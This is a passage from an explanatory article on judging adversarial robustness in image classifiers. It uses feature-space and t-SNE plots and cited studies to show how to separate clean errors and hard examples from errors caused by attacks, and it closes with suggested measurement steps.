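| Made wrong by the attack | 2,360 | 690 | 820 |

About 40% of TRADES's errors in the attacked row would have been there before the attack. The new method makes slightly fewer errors in total, but only because it makes fewer clean errors; the attack itself causes more errors than it does with TRADES. The clearer clusters are consistent with the better clean accuracy that Cao and colleagues report, but they aren't evidence that the attack changed fewer predictions.

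*Beckman Defense* (Subramanyam, 2023) illustrates a defence using a deliberately weak MNIST network with only two features and 51% accuracy. The defence rotates two copies of an image by 4 degrees in opposite directions and combines them, which is meant to suppress the attack. The plots show only the digits 0 and 1, which formed separate clusters before the attack, overlapped after it, and separated again once the defence had processed the attacked images. Subramanyam concluded that the defence cancels the effect of the attack.

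An accuracy of 51% means that the network misclassified about half of the clean test images, but it doesn't show how many of these were zeros or ones. Those two digits make up only 21% of the MNIST test set, so the network could have classified all of them correctly, or made many errors on them, and still scored 51% overall. The zeros can be well separated from the ones and still lie in the region for another digit, such as 6.

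For the same reason, the separation after the defence doesn't show that the network's answers became correct again. Checking this would require the share of zeros and ones that the network classified correctly at each stage. Subramanyam reports accuracies for much stronger networks on other datasets, but those attacks targeted the original image without taking the defence into account, so a better-designed attack might succeed more often.

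### Following an image from start to finish

In *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024) attacked only images that the network had classified correctly, and compared each one with its attacked version. They therefore did not count clean errors, which are images the network misclassified without any attack, as damage from the attack. They included the clean errors in their t-SNE maps but not in the comparison.

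They scored each layer by the share of clean images that overlapped with their attacked versions. A pair counted as overlapping if its two images were closer together on the map than the clean image was to the nearest clean image of another class.

Leaving out the clean errors matters for this score. Suppose we add an ordinary B image at (−3.8, 0.3) to the ten-image example. Its nearest A image is the confident clean error, 0.14 away, so a tiny movement would count as a failure to overlap. Without the clean error, the nearest A image is the borderline one, and the limit rises to 4.1. Correctly classified borderline images still affect the score because they can be close to images of another class.

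Valentim and colleagues tested a standard Wide ResNet and DENSER, a network designed by evolutionary search, on CIFAR-10. Neither had a defence against attacks, and both fell from clean accuracies of about 94–95% to almost zero under attack. In the first layers of both networks, nearly all pairs overlapped. In the Wide ResNet, overlap fell almost to zero in the last group of layers. In DENSER, under one type of attack, it dropped at an early layer, recovered almost completely and then fell to zero.

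The recovery could be real, since a later layer can bring two sets of features back together. It could also be an artifact of t-SNE, which made a new map for each layer. Valentim and colleagues could have checked by applying the same overlap test to the original features, without a map.

They repeated the analysis on ten random halves of the test set, but used only one trained network of each design. When they tried to retrain the networks, they couldn't reproduce the Wide ResNet's results, which they took as a sign that the way a network is trained may affect its robustness. The layer where overlap disappears could therefore differ in another network of the same design.

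The MMC study by Pang and colleagues includes a plot that makes an attack's effect easier to see. They gave an MNIST network a two-dimensional feature layer, so they could plot the features without a projection. The background shows all 10,000 clean test images, coloured by class. On top of this, each of two panels traces one randomly chosen image through 50 steps of PGD, with a black star at its clean starting point.

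The plot shows where each image started, which direction it went and when it reached another cluster. It was meant to compare attacks, and it showed that an attack designed for the MMC loss moved the images much more efficiently than a standard one. But two images are too few to measure how often an attack succeeds, and a network with two features may behave differently from one with 64. The path also depends on the attack, so a short one may only mean that the attack was weak. Stronger attacks later reduced the accuracy of an MMC network to zero.

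### Identical clean features, different robustness

Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, proves that a plot of the clean images alone, however good, can't in general show whether a network is robust. The proof constructs networks with identical clean features and very different robustness.

Each input in the construction consists of two numbers, u and v, between 0 and 1. There are four examples. Class 1 has (0.25, 0.4) and (0.25, 0.6), and class 2 has (0.75, 0.4) and (0.75, 0.6). A simple network turns each input into two features:

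z = (0.98 × (2 − 4u), 0.2 × (10v − 5))

The network predicts class 1 if the first feature is positive and class 2 if it is negative. The first feature is 0.98 for both class 1 examples and −0.98 for both class 2 examples, so it classifies all four correctly. The boundary is at u = 0.5, so u has to change by 0.25 before any prediction changes.

Another network computes the same features but adds two narrow spikes to the first feature. A downward spike starts at u = 0.25, reaches its full size of 1.96 after a distance η, and returns to zero after 2η. An upward spike of the same size and width starts at u = 0.75. Both spikes are zero at the four clean examples, so the clean features, scores and accuracy do not change.

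But the networks respond very differently to attack. With η = 0.01, moving u from 0.25 to 0.26 changes the first feature from 0.98 to −1.02, which puts the attacked example 0.04 from a clean example of class 2. The prediction already changes after a shift of about 0.005, compared with 0.25 for the simple network. A narrower spike would make this shift even smaller.

All four examples have a feature margin of 0.98 and are close to their own class's centre, so none of them is hard. A plot of their clean features would look perfect for both networks, and any score that uses only clean features would be the same for both.

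We can still learn something about clean errors from clean features. Suppose all classes are equally common and a classifier always picks the class with the nearest mean. Alqithami proves that its clean error rate is at most 4W/d², where W is the average squared distance from an image to its own class's mean and d is the shortest distance between two class means. If W is 1 and d is 8, the clean error rate can't exceed 6.25%. But the bound doesn't account for how far a small change in the input can move the features, which is what matters under attack.

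Chen and colleagues developed ROBY, a robustness score based on clean data. It combines the average distance from images to their class's centre with the average distance between class centres. Compact, widely separated classes count as more robust. They report that across ten network designs, ROBY agreed closely with the success rate of a strong attack and took 1% as long to compute.

Alqithami's construction is consistent with that result, but it means that a good ROBY score can't guarantee robustness. Networks trained in similar ways may well become compact and robust together, and the construction's spikes could be much steeper than any in a trained network. The correlation is most likely to fail when training aims directly for compact classes. In the experiments by Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the network with the most compact and best separated classes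 to zero. Alqithami also reports almost no accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 in image-classification experiments with training that controls class compactness.

Hard examples can affect ROBY too. In the ten-image example, the average distance from the A images to A's centre is 1.43. Grouping the images by predicted class instead moves the confident clean error to group B, where it is only 0.36 from the centre, and reduces the average for A to 0.73. The network's classes look more compact because one of its mistakes now counts as a typical B image. Chen and colleagues' definition doesn't make clear which grouping they used.

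### How to tell the two apart

The first step in separating hard examples from the effects of an attack is to record the network's prediction for every clean image and mark the clean errors in the plot. This avoids blaming the attack for mistakes the network had already made. The marks don't identify borderline images that the network classified correctly, so it also helps to shade each dot by its feature margin before the attack.

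The next step is to draw a line from each clean image to its attacked version, with both in the same projection, to show which images moved. In the ten-image example, a line would run from the borderline image's original position to B's centre, while the confident clean error would have no line. With thousands of images the plot becomes unreadable, so it is better to draw lines for a random sample than for a few chosen examples. In a t-SNE or UMAP plot, the length of a line is also a poor measure of how far the image moved in feature space.

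A comparison with random noise shows whether any small change would have had the same effect as the attack. If the attack shifts every colour value by 8/255, the noise can shift each value up or down at random by the same amount. Both changes then have the same length, about 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image. If the attack moves the features much farther than each of several random changes does, its effect depends on its direction as well as its size.

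This test is least useful for images very close to a boundary, because noise may change their predictions too. An image whose prediction doesn't change under noise isn't necessarily robust either. In Alqithami's network with spikes, random shifts of up to 0.01 in each number would change the prediction about a quarter of the time, but only because the input has two numbers. In an image with thousands of values, random noise could easily miss the directions that change the prediction.

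The most important step is to measure the changes in the full feature space, because a projection can distort them. The table gives these measurements for the ten-image example.

| Images | Feature margin before attack | Feature margin after attack | Distance moved | Source of any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight typical images | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1 | No error |
| Borderline example | 0.3 | −3.7 | 4 | Attack |
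| Confident clean error | −3.7 | −3.7 | 0 | Already there |

The distance an image moves in feature space doesn't determine whether its prediction changes, because the image can move a long way parallel to the decision boundary. Suppose an image moves 5 units and its margin falls by 3. It has moved 3 units towards the boundary and 4 units parallel to it, and it is still classified correctly if its original margin was above 3.

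Counting each image's neighbours by class before and after the attack, as Pócoš and colleagues did, can show whether an attacked image has joined the wrong class or only just crossed the boundary. Measuring input margins also helps. All these measurements depend on the strength of the attack, and a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is.

Rerunning t-SNE with new random starting points and perplexities can show whether a gap or an isolated dot comes from t-SNE itself, and retraining the network can show whether the result depends on one training run. Testing other network designs also helps, but agreement between models doesn't prove that an image is ambiguous. In Guo's study, most of the ImageNet images that every classifier got wrong were mislabelled.

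The last step is therefore to look at the images and their labels. Ideally, several people should label each image without seeing the network's prediction. If they agree that an image labelled A really shows a B, the network was right to place it near B's centre and the label is wrong. If they disagree, the image may be ambiguous, although people can also agree on an image that every network misclassifies.

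When a network misclassifies a clean image that has a correct label, an occlusion test can help find the cause. Researchers cover one part of the image with a plain patch, record the prediction, and repeat with the patch in other places. If the network misclassifies a shark on sand but gets it right when the sand is covered, the background probably caused the mistake.

Covering part of an image can make it unlike the images the network was trained on, so the prediction may change because of the patch rather than what it hides. Varying the patch's colour and size, and covering unimportant areas for comparison, makes it less likely that the two effects are confused. Occlusion works poorly if the object and the misleading detail overlap. The test is best run on the clean image, because a patch on an attacked image also hides part of the attack, which alone may restore the right answer.
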